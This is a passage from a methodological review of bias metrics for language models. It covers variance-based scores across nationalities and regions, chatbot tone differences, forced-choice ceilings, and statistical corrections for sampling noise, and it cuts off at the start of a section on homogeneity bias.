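Other researchers have mostly measured spread with the variance or standard deviation. They have studied masked models, early chatbots and, in 2026, commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The results depend heavily on whether they measure the spread of probabilities, writing styles, distances, ratings or choices.

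### Variance across 30 nationalities

A year before HERB, Ahn and Oh (2021), in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*, proposed the Categorical Bias score. It extends the log-probability bias score, which compares two words such as "he" and "she", to any number of groups. A masked model fills the blank in a sentence such as "People from ___ are pirates" with each of 30 country names. Ahn and Oh correct each name's probability in the same way as the older score, then take the logarithm and calculate the variance over the countries:

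CB = 1/(|T| · |A|) · Σ Σ Var(log P′)

P′ is the corrected probability. The sums run over a set T of ten templates and a set A of 70 attributes, mostly occupations but also words such as "refugee" and "enemy". The score is zero if each attribute changes the probability of every country by the same factor.

With two groups, the variance gives nearly the same information as the older score. In the earlier example with "nurse", the difference was about −1.8, and the variance is 0.80, a quarter of the squared difference. Squaring removes the sign, so the variance doesn't show which group the model associates with nursing.

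Unlike HERB, the score cancels the effect of a name that is rare in every sentence.

Individual sentences give believable results. For "A person from ___ is an enemy", a Korean version of BERT gave Japan 31% of the total corrected probability, far ahead of Israel with 13%. An English version spread it more evenly, with 9% for America, 8% for Iraq and 7% for Syria. For "pirates", Somalia came first in English, German and Korean.

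The scores for whole languages are harder to believe. Ahn and Oh compared multilingual BERT, a single model trained on text in many languages, with separate models for each language.

| Language | Separate model | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| German | 5.8 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 12.4 | 0.98 |
| Turkish | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Arabic | 3.7 | 85.4 |
| Chinese | 65.4 | 208.3 |
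| Korean | 15.3 | 392.9 |
| Greek | 16.1 | 1,006.5 |

A variance of 0.66 means a standard deviation of 0.81, so a typical attribute makes a country about 2.2 times more or less likely than the average country. The Korean variance of 392.9 means a standard deviation of 19.8, which raises that factor to about 400 million. Stereotypes about which nationalities become plumbers or accountants can't plausibly be that strong.

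Names that take several tokens probably explain part of this. Ahn and Oh give the model one blank for each token of a name and multiply the tokens' probabilities, so the logarithms add up. If an attribute halves the probability of every token, log P′ falls by 0.69 for a one-token name and by 2.77 for a four-token name.

The order of the languages fits this explanation. With multilingual BERT, the four languages in Latin script score at most 10.6 and the four in other scripts score at least 85. The model's tokenizer tends to split words in other scripts into more pieces, and it cuts Chinese into single characters, so a Chinese country name usually takes at least two tokens.

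A check on the list of countries also supports this. When Ahn and Oh added North Korea, Pakistan, Romania, Switzerland and Morocco, the score of their further-trained Spanish model rose from 10.6 to 33.2. To raise the score that much, the five names must typically lie at least 13 log units from the average of the other 30, a factor of over 400,000. Prejudice against Romanians or the Swiss seems an unlikely cause. The number of tokens in a name may be part of the explanation, since "Corea del Norte" takes at least three.

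Splitting names into pieces can't fully explain the scores, though. Even if the model's predictions for all the pieces of a name varied together, a name with W pieces would have W² times the variance of a one-piece name. The Korean score is about 600 times the English one, which would require names of about 24 pieces. The model's predictions for each piece must also be much less stable in Korean. Ahn and Oh blame a shortage of training text, an explanation that fits Korean better than Chinese.

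More training on ordinary text lowered the Chinese score from 208.3 to 21.7 and the Korean one from 392.9 to 261.2. Much of the original Chinese score therefore probably reflected the model's poor grasp of the language. Comparing one model before and after a change, in one language, is safer than comparing languages. Even then, the score may fall while the bias shifts to a new target. When Ahn and Oh reduced the Korean model's score, another country replaced Japan as the most likely "enemy".

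### How a chatbot's tone varies

A chatbot can also talk differently to different groups. When a user mentioned being a woman who is hard of hearing, Meta's BlenderBot 2.0 replied that it was sorry to hear that. In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) built the HolisticBias dataset to find such patterns. It combines nearly 600 descriptors, such as "Deaf", "Catholic" and "left-handed", with 26 templates.

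They collected at least 240,000 replies from each chatbot and ran them through a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a reply is to belong to each of 217 styles, such as "sympathetic" or "curious". Before classifying a reply, they replaced any mention of the descriptor with "left-handed", so that the word itself wouldn't affect the result. Their main score, Full Gen Bias, is

FGB = (1/T) · Σₜ Σₛ Var(p̄ₜₛ)

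Here T is the number of templates, p̄ₜₛ is the average probability of style s in the replies to one descriptor in template t, and the variance is taken over the descriptors. Suppose there are only two descriptors, and the average probability of a sympathetic reply is 0.5 for "Deaf" and 0.1 for "left-handed". The variance for that style is 0.04. If both get curious replies with a probability of 0.2, the variance for curiosity is 0, so it adds nothing.

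Because the score is a sum over styles, researchers can split it into parts. These are the results for BlenderBot 2.0, multiplied by 1,000.

| Version | Full score | Sympathy | Envy | Curiosity | Confusion | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.46 | 4.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Large | 8.89 | 2.77 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Large, retrained to reduce the score | 6.74 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

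The small version has a lower full score than the large one, but the sympathy in its replies varies more between descriptors. Retraining cut the large version's full score by 24%, mostly by making sympathy more even, but hateful and envious replies became more uneven, which the full score alone doesn't show.

The size of each part depends on how finely the classifier divides the styles. The confusion group has five styles and envy has one. Suppose one descriptor raises the probability of a confused reply from 0 to 0.2 and another leaves it at 0. If confusion were a single style, the variance between the two descriptors would be 0.01. If the classifier spreads the 0.2 evenly over five near-synonymous styles, the five variances add up to only 0.002. Smith and colleagues therefore also added up the probabilities within each group before taking the variance, which made curiosity and confusion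 larger relative to envy.

They also measured how predictable sentences about a category's descriptors were to GPT-2 and BlenderBot. For each pair of descriptors in a category, they tested whether sentences with one were systematically less predictable than sentences with the other, and reported the share of pairs with a significant difference. For GPT-2 and the template "I love [people]", the share was 78% for a mixed category that includes military service and job status, but 38% for nationality. A single extreme descriptor can't dominate this score the way it can dominate a variance. However, the score ignores the size of each difference, and testing more sentences would make smaller differences significant.

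Smith and colleagues define bias as any difference between groups, whether benign or harmful, and leave it to others to decide which differences matter. This definition doesn't assume that a model should treat all subgroups alike, so a high score isn't necessarily a fault. They point out that few people would object to a sympathetic reply to someone who has just lost their job.

### Distance from a reply without an identity

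In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) had five chat models play a character in 100 social scenarios, for example a supervisor whose approval an employee needs. They ran each scenario first without identities and then with an identity for each person, such as a Hispanic supervisor and a white employee. Another model converted every reply into an embedding of 768 numbers. The cosine distance between the two replies' embeddings (one minus their cosine similarity) measures how much the identities changed the meaning.

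They averaged this distance over the scenarios for each combination of identities, calculated the standard deviation across the combinations within a category such as religion, and averaged these over all the categories. They did the same for quality, measured by how often GPT-4o mini preferred the reply with identities to the one without.

In half of the scenarios, the character had power over the other person. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of distances was 0.0214 in those scenarios and 0.0151 in the rest. The two figures were nearly the same for GPT-4o mini, at 0.0100 and 0.0097, and for Qwen2 7B the spread was lower with a power difference, at 0.0114 compared with 0.0125. The spread in quality was higher with a power difference for all five models, rising from 0.052 to 0.080 for GPT-4o mini. Power therefore seems to affect the quality of the replies more consistently than their content,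 although human judges agreed only moderately with GPT-4o mini's preferences.

The spread of distances can miss large differences between the replies for different identities. For example, in two dimensions, the reply without identities might point straight ahead, the reply for one identity 45 degrees to the left, and the reply for another 45 degrees to the right. The replies for the two identities are both at a cosine distance of 0.29 from the reply without identities, so the standard deviation of the distances is zero. But they are at right angles to each other, with a cosine distance of 1 between them. HERB's average distance between pairs would detect this difference.

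Tan and Lee learned more from the average distances themselves, which showed that identities such as middle-aged, native-born and non-disabled changed the replies least. This suggests that the models assume these identities when a prompt names none. Gemma 2 9B used patronising words such as "honey" and "kid" when asked to play an old person addressing a young one, but some difference was part of the task of playing that role.

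### Rating the residents of 34 regions

The most recent large test of this kind, Di and colleagues' 2026 study, uses China's 34 provincial-level regions as the subgroups. Its framework is called Stereotypes-to-Decisions (S2D).

The ratings cover four traits related to warmth (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four related to competence (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition). For each trait, the bias scores are the standard deviation over the regions and the range:

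σ = √( (1/33) · Σ (Sᵣ − μ)² )

Δ = highest S − lowest S

where Sᵣ is the rating of region r and μ is the average over all 34. The average standard deviation was 0.66 for GLM-5.2, 0.64 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 5, with the other three models in between. The ratings varied most for ambition, on which GLM-5.2 gave Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Hong Kong 5.0 and Tibet 2.0. They varied least for trustworthiness.

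The standard deviation and the range can rank models differently. For capability, GLM-5.2 had a larger standard deviation than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.78 vs. 0.70) but a smaller range (2.33 vs. 2.50). The range depends on only the highest- and lowest-rated regions, so a single unusual rating can change it considerably.

The model is prompted to give its "default impression" of a region's residents. This wording invites stereotypes, and a model could respond by reporting what people in China commonly think. The ratings are therefore better evidence that a model has learned the stereotypes and will repeat them on request than that it will act on them.

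### What do the ratings follow?

Competence ratings closely followed the size of a region's economy. Across the 31 mainland regions, the rank correlation between competence ratings and GDP averaged 0.81 for the six models and was at least 0.76 for each. The average correlation between warmth ratings and GDP was −0.33.

GDP here is the total for a region, not the amount per person. Henan has a larger GDP than Beijing, although its disposable income per person is little more than a third of Beijing's. Competence correlated less strongly with disposable income per person (0.68) than with GDP. The models may be responding to how prominent a region is as well as to how rich its people are. Neither GDP nor disposable income measures how intelligent or diligent the residents are.

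Five of the six models had a significant negative correlation between their warmth and competence ratings. Claude Sonnet 5 gave Shanghai its highest rating for capability, 4.5, and one of its two lowest for friendliness, 3.0. Averaging all eight traits into one favourability score would partly cancel out these opposing differences.

The models also ranked the regions in largely the same order. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.88 for competence and 0.76 for warmth. Such agreement would be very unlikely if the differences between regions were mostly random. But the models could have learned the same stereotypes from similar text, so their agreement doesn't show that the ratings are fair or accurate.

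This agreement also helps explain the difference between the models with the most and least spread-out ratings. GLM-5.2's competence ratings varied about one and a half times as much as Claude Sonnet 5's, but the correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.92. On competence, GLM-5.2 mostly ranks the subgroups in the same order as Claude Sonnet 5 but rates them further apart. A smaller standard deviation can therefore reflect milder judgements even when the ranking is much the same.

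The rankings from Chinese and English prompts were also fairly similar, with correlations of at least 0.75. GLM-5.2's average competence rating was 0.74 lower in English, so a comparison of averages would have depended much more on the language.

### Choosing between two people

The choices between people from different regions come from nine tasks, three each on education, occupations and social relationships. In one, a university can send only one of two equally qualified students abroad. In another, the model picks the more trustworthy of two people to handle an important matter. The prompt requires a choice even if the two seem equal.

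A region's score is the share of its 66 comparisons that it wins. The table gives each model's average standard deviation over the eight traits and over the nine tasks.

| Model | Ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

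The columns use different scales, so only the order of the models within each column is comparable. GLM-5.2 has the most spread in its ratings and the least in its choices. Claude Sonnet 5 has the least spread in its ratings and, together with Qwen3.7-Plus, the most in its choices.

In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 had to pick the more trustworthy of two people with identical backgrounds, abilities and records. Someone from Shandong won every comparison and someone from Henan won none, which is hard to defend as a judgement of the evidence.

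The occupation tasks are more ambiguous. They ask which of two people is more likely to work as, for example, a cleaner, a nurse or a lawyer, and give only each person's home region. Real employment patterns differ between regions, so an accurate model would also produce a spread. A high score can also be unfavorable. All six models picked the person from Henan in at least 97% of comparisons for low-prestige jobs such as construction worker and courier.

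A standard deviation also doesn't show which subgroups a model favors. For the place abroad, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 had similar standard deviations, 0.30 and 0.27, but favored different students. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the student from Shanghai in 97% of comparisons and the one from Tibet in 12%, whereas GLM-5.2 chose Shanghai in 36% and Tibet in 97%. GLM-5.2 may have favored students because they came from poorer regions. On education as a whole, its rankings had correlations of only −0.02 to 0.40 with those of the other models.

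### Why the choice score stops at 0.302

The choice score has a ceiling that a model can reach with very slight preferences. If a model always follows one strict ranking, the top region wins all its comparisons, the next wins 32/33 of them, and so on down to zero. The standard deviation of these 34 evenly spaced scores is

√(34 · 35/12) / 33 ≈ 0.302.

No other set of results gives a higher value. Di and colleagues report 54 values, ten of which are 0.30. The averages for all six models are between 86% and 94% of the ceiling.

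Two hypothetical models give the 34 regions evenly spaced ratings, one from 3.00 to 3.33 and the other from 1 to 5. Both always choose the person from the higher-rated region. The standard deviations of their ratings are 0.10 and 1.21, but both have a choice score of 0.302, because the score measures how consistently a model ranks the regions, not how strongly it prefers one to another.

A score below the ceiling doesn't always mean milder preferences either. A model that always picks the first person named has a standard deviation of zero, even if it would favor some regions when asked another way. Circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, also lower the score. The small gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 could have any of these causes.

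Forcing a choice can create a difference that wouldn't appear otherwise. A pilot study in *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, play a professor who receives a single request for a paper, a dataset or a CV. The models approved every request, whatever the requester's country. Clear preferences appeared only when the models could help just one of two people.

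These preferences differed in direction from most of those in S2D. The three large commercial models favoured people from the Global South, especially from low-income countries, while the two small open models favoured the Global North. The difference from S2D is probably due in part to the tasks, since a professor sharing a paper may consider who needs it most, while several of the S2D tasks involve judging who is likely to do better. The "Global South" category also hid differences among its members, which included Qatar and Singapore. The large models' preference for it was weak or absent when the two countries being compared had equal incomes.

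A forced choice is still a reasonable test for a system that has to allocate something scarce, because a slight preference applied consistently can exclude one region's people completely. To measure how strong the preference is, a researcher could add a "no difference" option, or raise one candidate's exam results until the model changes its choice. The number of extra points a student from Henan needs to be chosen over one from Shanghai would be easier to interpret than a standard deviation near its ceiling.

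### One model with opposite results

The ceiling explains why all the choice scores are so close together, but Claude Sonnet 5's choices don't just exaggerate the differences in its ratings. It rated Henan, Hunan and Hubei equally trustworthy, at 3.0, but when it had to choose the more trustworthy person, those regions won 0%, 24% and 55% of their comparisons. Either the ratings didn't show distinctions that the model could make, or they left out associations that affect its choices.

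Claude Sonnet 5 therefore shouldn't be called the least or the most biased of the six, because its bias depends on the task. The differences are relatively mild when it describes regions, but when it has to choose between equally qualified people, a person's home region could decide the outcome.

Different signed bias scores also give inconsistent comparisons of the same models. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests of gender bias on ten models. On one test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.16, but on another they scored 0.26 and 0.24. Two of the older tests gave nearly every model a score close to zero, so they barely distinguished between them.

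### Later work on regions and nations

Later in 2026, two studies used other ways to compare subgroups. *CultureConverse* (2026) simulates conversations that call for cultural knowledge of East and Southeast Asia, and measures the gap in average quality score between the best-served and worst-served subgroups. The gap was consistently widest for regional identity and close to zero for age and gender. This suggests that regional differences deserve at least as much attention as the ones researchers usually test. However, adding subgroups to a category can widen the gap but never narrow it, so categories with more subgroups tend to show wider gaps.

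Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, give each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council a reference based on its own behavior, rejecting equal treatment as the standard for judging countries. In their vote test, a model represents a country and votes on 66 resolutions that the Council didn't adopt. If the country voted against a resolution and the model votes for it, the country's score rises by 1. The opposite mistake lowers it by 1, and mistakes involving an abstention count for half as much.

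This is close to measuring errors instead of answers, and it preserves direction, which a standard deviation does not. Across five tests and four models, the outputs made China and Russia look more opposed to resolutions than their references implied, and made Britain, France and the United States look more supportive.

The references are not equally convincing. A recorded vote is a sound standard for a simulated vote, but a voting record doesn't show which country is more "irresponsible", since a country may have good reasons to oppose a resolution. In another test, Choi and colleagues tell the model that a permanent member vetoed a resolution that had in fact passed, and ask which member it was. They treat frequent answers of "Russia" as bias, but Russia has used its veto more often than any other member, so this could also be a sensible guess.

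Their models, which include GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, are older than those in S2D. Neither their study nor AlDahoul and colleagues' study repeats the S2D tests on models released since July 2026, so it is unclear whether newer models also give mild ratings but make one-sided choices.

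## How much of a measured spread is noise?

A model that treats all 34 Chinese regions alike would still give them slightly different average ratings, because each average comes from a limited number of answers. This sampling noise tends to make the measured spread between regions too high. A mean-difference score can be too high or too low in any one test, but these errors cancel over many tests.

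### Why noise adds to a spread

Suppose a model's true rating is 5 for each of two countries, and each measured rating is off by 1, equally likely to be too high or too low. The two measured ratings then have four equally likely combinations.

| First country | Second country | First minus second | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
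| Average | | 0 | 1 |

The variance here divides by the number of countries minus one. The difference and the variance are both wrong in two of the four tests. The difference is too high once and too low once, but the variance is too high both times because it can't fall below zero.

A mean-difference score loses this advantage if the researcher drops the sign. The general fairness test between two groups uses the absolute difference, which also averages 1 in this example.

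Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, worked out how much noise adds to the variance:

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) · Σ σₖ²

K is the number of groups, and σₖ is the standard error of group k's result, or how far the measured result typically lies from the true one. In the example, both standard errors are 1, so noise adds 1. The formula follows from writing each measured result as the true value plus an error. Squaring the measured result's distance from the mean gives the squared true distance, the squared error, and twice the product of the true distance and the error. The product averages zero, but the squared error is positive on average.

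Lum and colleagues studied how a classifier's performance varies between groups of people. One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people, and the classifier is right 80% of the time for every group, so the true variance between groups is zero. The squared standard error of a share p from n observations is p(1 − p)/n, which here is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. Noise alone therefore gives an expected measured variance of 0.0032, which is a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. The highest and lowest measured accuracies would typically be about 28 points apart.

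Noise matters much less when the real differences are large. In another simulation, the true accuracies run evenly from 10% to 90%. The true variance is 0.055, and noise adds about 0.004, which only raises the standard deviation from about 0.23 to 0.24.

Using a different measure of spread doesn't solve the problem. Lum and colleagues tested six measures, and all were too high on average. They included the range, which Di and colleagues use, and the mean absolute deviation, which Manvi and colleagues use.

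### Why many small subgroups look worse

Lum and colleagues also divided 5,000 people evenly among different numbers of groups, so that more groups meant fewer people in each. If the classifier is right 80% of the time for everyone, noise alone gives these standard deviations:

| Groups | People per group | Standard deviation from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 333 | 0.022 |
| 40 | 125 | 0.036 |
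| 100 | 50 | 0.057 |

If the 15 groups were age brackets and the 40 were languages, a developer could wrongly conclude that the classifier was less fair across languages than across ages.

Template tests usually give every country the same number of sentences, so the expected variance from noise doesn't depend on the number of countries, but the expected range grows with it. With 50 observations per group, noise would put the highest and lowest of 10 groups about 17 points apart, compared with 28 for 100 groups. The number of observations per country can become unequal if a chat model refuses more questions about some countries than about others.

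Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups may exclude people who are already marginalised. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) keeps these groups and estimates their results using a regression on characteristics such as age and race.

### Subtracting the noise

Since the formula gives the expected size of the noise, a researcher can subtract it:

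corrected variance = measured variance − (1/K) · Σ σ̂ₖ²

The hat marks an estimate from the data. William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954. When the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero, which makes the corrected variance slightly too high on average.

The correction depends on good estimates of the standard errors, which are hard to get for very small groups. With one observation, the measured share is either 0 or 1, so p(1 − p)/n is zero and the correction subtracts nothing. The same happens if a chat model makes the same choice in all five runs, even though it would sometimes choose differently.

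Researchers usually also want an interval around the estimate, and they often compute it with the bootstrap. In the example, they would draw 50 people at random from each group of 50, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculate the variance. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A good 95% interval contains the true value in about 95% of tests.

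Bootstrapping a measure of spread adds sampling noise a second time. Noise in the original sample already makes the groups look different, and resampling moves them further apart. With 100 identical groups, the expected variance after resampling is about 0.0063. Subtracting the usual noise estimate still leaves about 0.003, with an interval that excludes zero.

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers of noise from each redrawn variance. In place of p(1 − p)/n, they use

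2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

for each group, where p is now the redrawn share. They ran 1,000 simulations of four cases and counted how often the interval contained the true variance.

| True accuracy | People per group | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| 80% for all | 10 to 90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| 10% to 90% | 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
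| 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the classifier performed equally well for every group, the ordinary intervals never contained the true value, whatever the group sizes.

The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records to predict who earns over $50,000. In the test data, 27% of people were aged 26 to 35, but only 0.1%, or about 15 people, were over 85. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the classifier recognised high earners more often in some racial and age groups than in others. With the double correction, the intervals included zero, so the data can't establish that the classifier treats the groups differently, although it may.

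### What counts as noise in a language model?

To apply this to a language model, a researcher has to decide what would change if someone repeated the test. A chat model's answers can change from run to run. Di and colleagues averaged five runs, which divides the variance of this noise by five. Claude Sonnet 5's ratings of regions had an average standard deviation of 0.43. For noise to account for half of that variance, its ratings of the same region would need a standard deviation of about 0.68 between runs, which is large on a scale from 1 to 5. Noise between runs is therefore probably a small part of the measured spread.

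HERB doesn't have this kind of noise because it uses fixed probabilities. Its noise comes from the choice of words and template, since a different choice would give different scores. ALBERT's overall score hardly changed when Li and colleagues replaced some of the words, but a stable score can still contain a lot of noise. In the simulation with 100 identical groups, for example, the measured variance is close to 0.0032 nearly every time, and all of it is noise.

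Suppose a model has no regional stereotypes, so every sentence would score −2 except for quirks in how a region's name combines with a particular word and template. If these quirks are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, two regions will be about 0.07 apart after scaling. That is close to ALBERT's plain score of 0.074. A longer word list wouldn't reduce this distance, because every description has its own axis and adds its own noise. Averaging each sentence score over ten templates would reduce it to about 0.02, if the quirks differ from one template to the next.

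Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, found a similar problem with WEAT and another embedding score. They simulated data without the bias in question and easily obtained results like the published ones. They blame small word lists, and also significance tests that treat an average over many words as a single exact observation.

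Wording matters for chat models too. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 200 stereotype statements. Asking the same question three times produced conflicting answers in 6.3% of cases, and using three equivalent wordings raised this to 10.5%. For a fixed number of questions, using a single template gave an average error of 10.6 points, measured against results from 18 test conditions. Spreading the questions at random over those conditions reduced the error to 1.9 points.

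The order of the answer options can affect a model's decisions much more than the random seed does. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) repeated 1.19 million decisions with different random seeds, and 0.52% changed. Swapping the order of the options changed 38% to 73% of decisions in some models.

Averaging over repeated answers and alternative wordings reduces noise, but not the effect of a choice that stays fixed throughout a test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives temperature and the scoring method as examples. Collecting more answers at one temperature doesn't show how far apart the regions would be at another.

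Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compare noise with signal directly. They gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys and calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation between repeated answers, σ_prompt is the standard deviation between 30 versions of the prompt, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 valid combinations of model and question. A researcher studying regional bias could put the spread between regions in the denominator. A ratio above 1 is a warning about relying on a single answer, but the average of many answers and wordings can still be precise.

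Noise also affects tests that count how many decisions change when only a person's race or sex changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment in which six models changed their clinical decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases when given the identical prompt again. A change rate below a model's rate on identical prompts isn't by itself evidence of bias. The direction of the changes can still point to bias, because chance is an unlikely explanation if almost all of them disadvantage Black patients.

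### Average stereotype and variation between contexts

In *Bias and Volatility*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) treat variation between contexts as a risk in its own right. They measured how strongly language models associate occupations with men or women, using sentence templates from Wikipedia such as "The [occupation] said that [pronoun]".

The risk in each template is p/0.5 − 1, where p is the larger of the model's probabilities for the two genders. It is 0 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty. The total risk is the average of this value over templates. The bias risk uses the same formula, but p is the larger of each gender's average probability over templates. The volatility risk is the total risk minus the bias risk.

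They illustrate this with two models and three contexts. The first three columns give the probability of one gender.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Total risk | Bias risk | Volatility risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Model 2's preferences cancel in the average, although it favours one gender in two of the three contexts.

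Bias risk was larger than volatility risk in all 12 language models that Liu and colleagues tested. T5 had the highest total risk, 0.870, of which volatility contributed 0.001. Volatility mattered most for ALBERT, where it contributed 0.076 of 0.329. The chat versions of Llama 2 had less bias risk than the base versions but more volatility risk.

But a low volatility risk doesn't mean that a model is consistent. Suppose its probabilities for one gender are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The risks are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.5, and the average probability of 0.75 also gives a risk of 0.5. The volatility risk is zero even though the strength of the stereotype varies widely, because with two genders only changes in the stereotype's direction affect it.

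Whether this variation is noise depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. A researcher estimating a model's general attitude to nurses would want to average it out, but one estimating how often the model makes a stereotyped prediction should keep it, because a bias towards men in one sentence doesn't undo a bias towards women in another.

### Sensitivity within a subgroup and divergence between subgroups

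A model may also respond differently depending on how people write. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) had a Llama 2 model rephrase questions as if a white woman, a white man, a Black woman or a Black man had asked them. They then gave these to another model, OpenThinker2-7B. One task was to predict whether someone in the census records earned over $50,000, and the facts about that person were the same in every version.

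Sensitivity and divergence are separate quantities. Sensitivity is the conditional entropy of the answers within a subgroup, H(Ŷ | X, t, g), where Ŷ is the answer, X the phrasing, t the task and g the subgroup. It is zero if repeating any one phrasing always gives the same answer, and highest if all answers are equally likely for every phrasing. Divergence is the distance between the distributions of answers for two subgroups. If a model answers "over $50,000" 60% of the time for every subgroup, its answers vary within each subgroup but the divergence is zero.

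On the income task, sensitivity was 0.28 for the Black woman's phrasing and between 0.04 and 0.11 for the others. Accuracy was 60% for her phrasing and 70% to 75% for the rest. The largest divergence, 0.16, was between the Black woman's phrasing and the Black man's.

Separating the quantities doesn't remove noise from the divergence. Suppose the true chance of a "yes" is 50% for two subgroups. With five answers each, the measured shares will differ by 25 percentage points on average, and with 50 answers each, by 8 points. Zhong and colleagues don't report the divergence between two random halves of the same subgroup, which would show how much divergence to expect from noise alone. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) makes this kind of comparison by looking for differences between groups that exceed the natural variation within them.

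Taking a majority vote over several phrasings lowered the divergences on the income task to about 0.09 or less. Voting gives users more stable answers, but it also reduces noise, so some of the drop could have occurred without any real difference between the subgroups. Another problem is that the phrasings can differ in more than style. In a published example, Llama's version for a Black woman ends with a refusal to use stereotyped language.

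### Comparing the spread with shuffled data

Without a formula for the noise, a researcher can estimate it by shuffling. Wongso and colleagues did this in the image-classification part of their study. They wanted to know whether the errors clustered in particular places, but their clustering score also rises when a model simply makes a lot of errors. They therefore randomly reassigned the correct and incorrect results to locations and calculated

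corrected score = score with the real locations − score with the shuffled locations.

Shuffling keeps the number of errors the same but destroys any geographic pattern. In one test, four models with downloadable weights saw only the coordinates of everyday photos and had to guess what the photos showed. They were wrong at least 93% of the time, and the correction reduced their raw scores from 381–395 to 9–23. When the same models could see the images, in a test of satellite image classification, the correction reduced their scores only from 360–381 to 354–370, so nearly all of that clustering was geographic.

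The same method would work for ratings of regions. A researcher would pool all the individual answers, assign them to regions at random, and recalculate the spread. Wongso and colleagues shuffled only once, but repeating the shuffle many times would also show how large a spread can arise by chance. Subtracting the shuffled variance removes slightly too much, because the pool includes the real differences between regions. With five answers per region, about 80% of the true variance would remain, and with 50, about 98%. Subtracting the squared standard errors therefore gives a more accurate estimate of the variance.

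A spread well above the shuffled baseline shows that the region affects the answers, but not why. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, found a similar limitation in tests of combined identities. For example, suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add up, the ratings for a Muslim woman are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference. A common test flags this as a special bias against Muslim women because 5 is more than 3 or 4.

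Comparing the result with shuffled data doesn't correct the mistake, because shuffling removes the separate effects of gender and religion along with any special effect of the combination. Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets in which no combination had a special effect. With the shuffled baseline, the common test wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations per dataset. Their method, which keeps the separate effects in the baseline, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09.

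Rare names and names with several tokens cause the same problem in tests of regions. Shuffling answers among all countries breaks the link between the answers and these features, so subtracting the shuffled baseline doesn't remove the features' effect on the spread. A better baseline would shuffle answers only among countries whose names are about equally common and have the same number of tokens.

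## Can too little spread also be a bias?

HERB treats a smaller spread as less bias, but some researchers worry about portrayals that vary too little. They study homogeneity bias, the tendency to portray members of one group as more alike than members of another. A model would have this bias if its stories about Asian women resembled one another more than its stories about white men did, even if every story was flattering.

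The idea comes from social psychology, where studies from 1980 onwards found that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Later work traced part of this to status. Members of dominant groups still saw outsiders as more alike, but members of subordinate groups tended to see their own group as more uniform. Psychologists also found that seeing a group as varied reduces stereotyping and discrimination, so portraying a group as uniform could do harm that a test for insulting words would miss.

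### 52,000 short texts about eight groups

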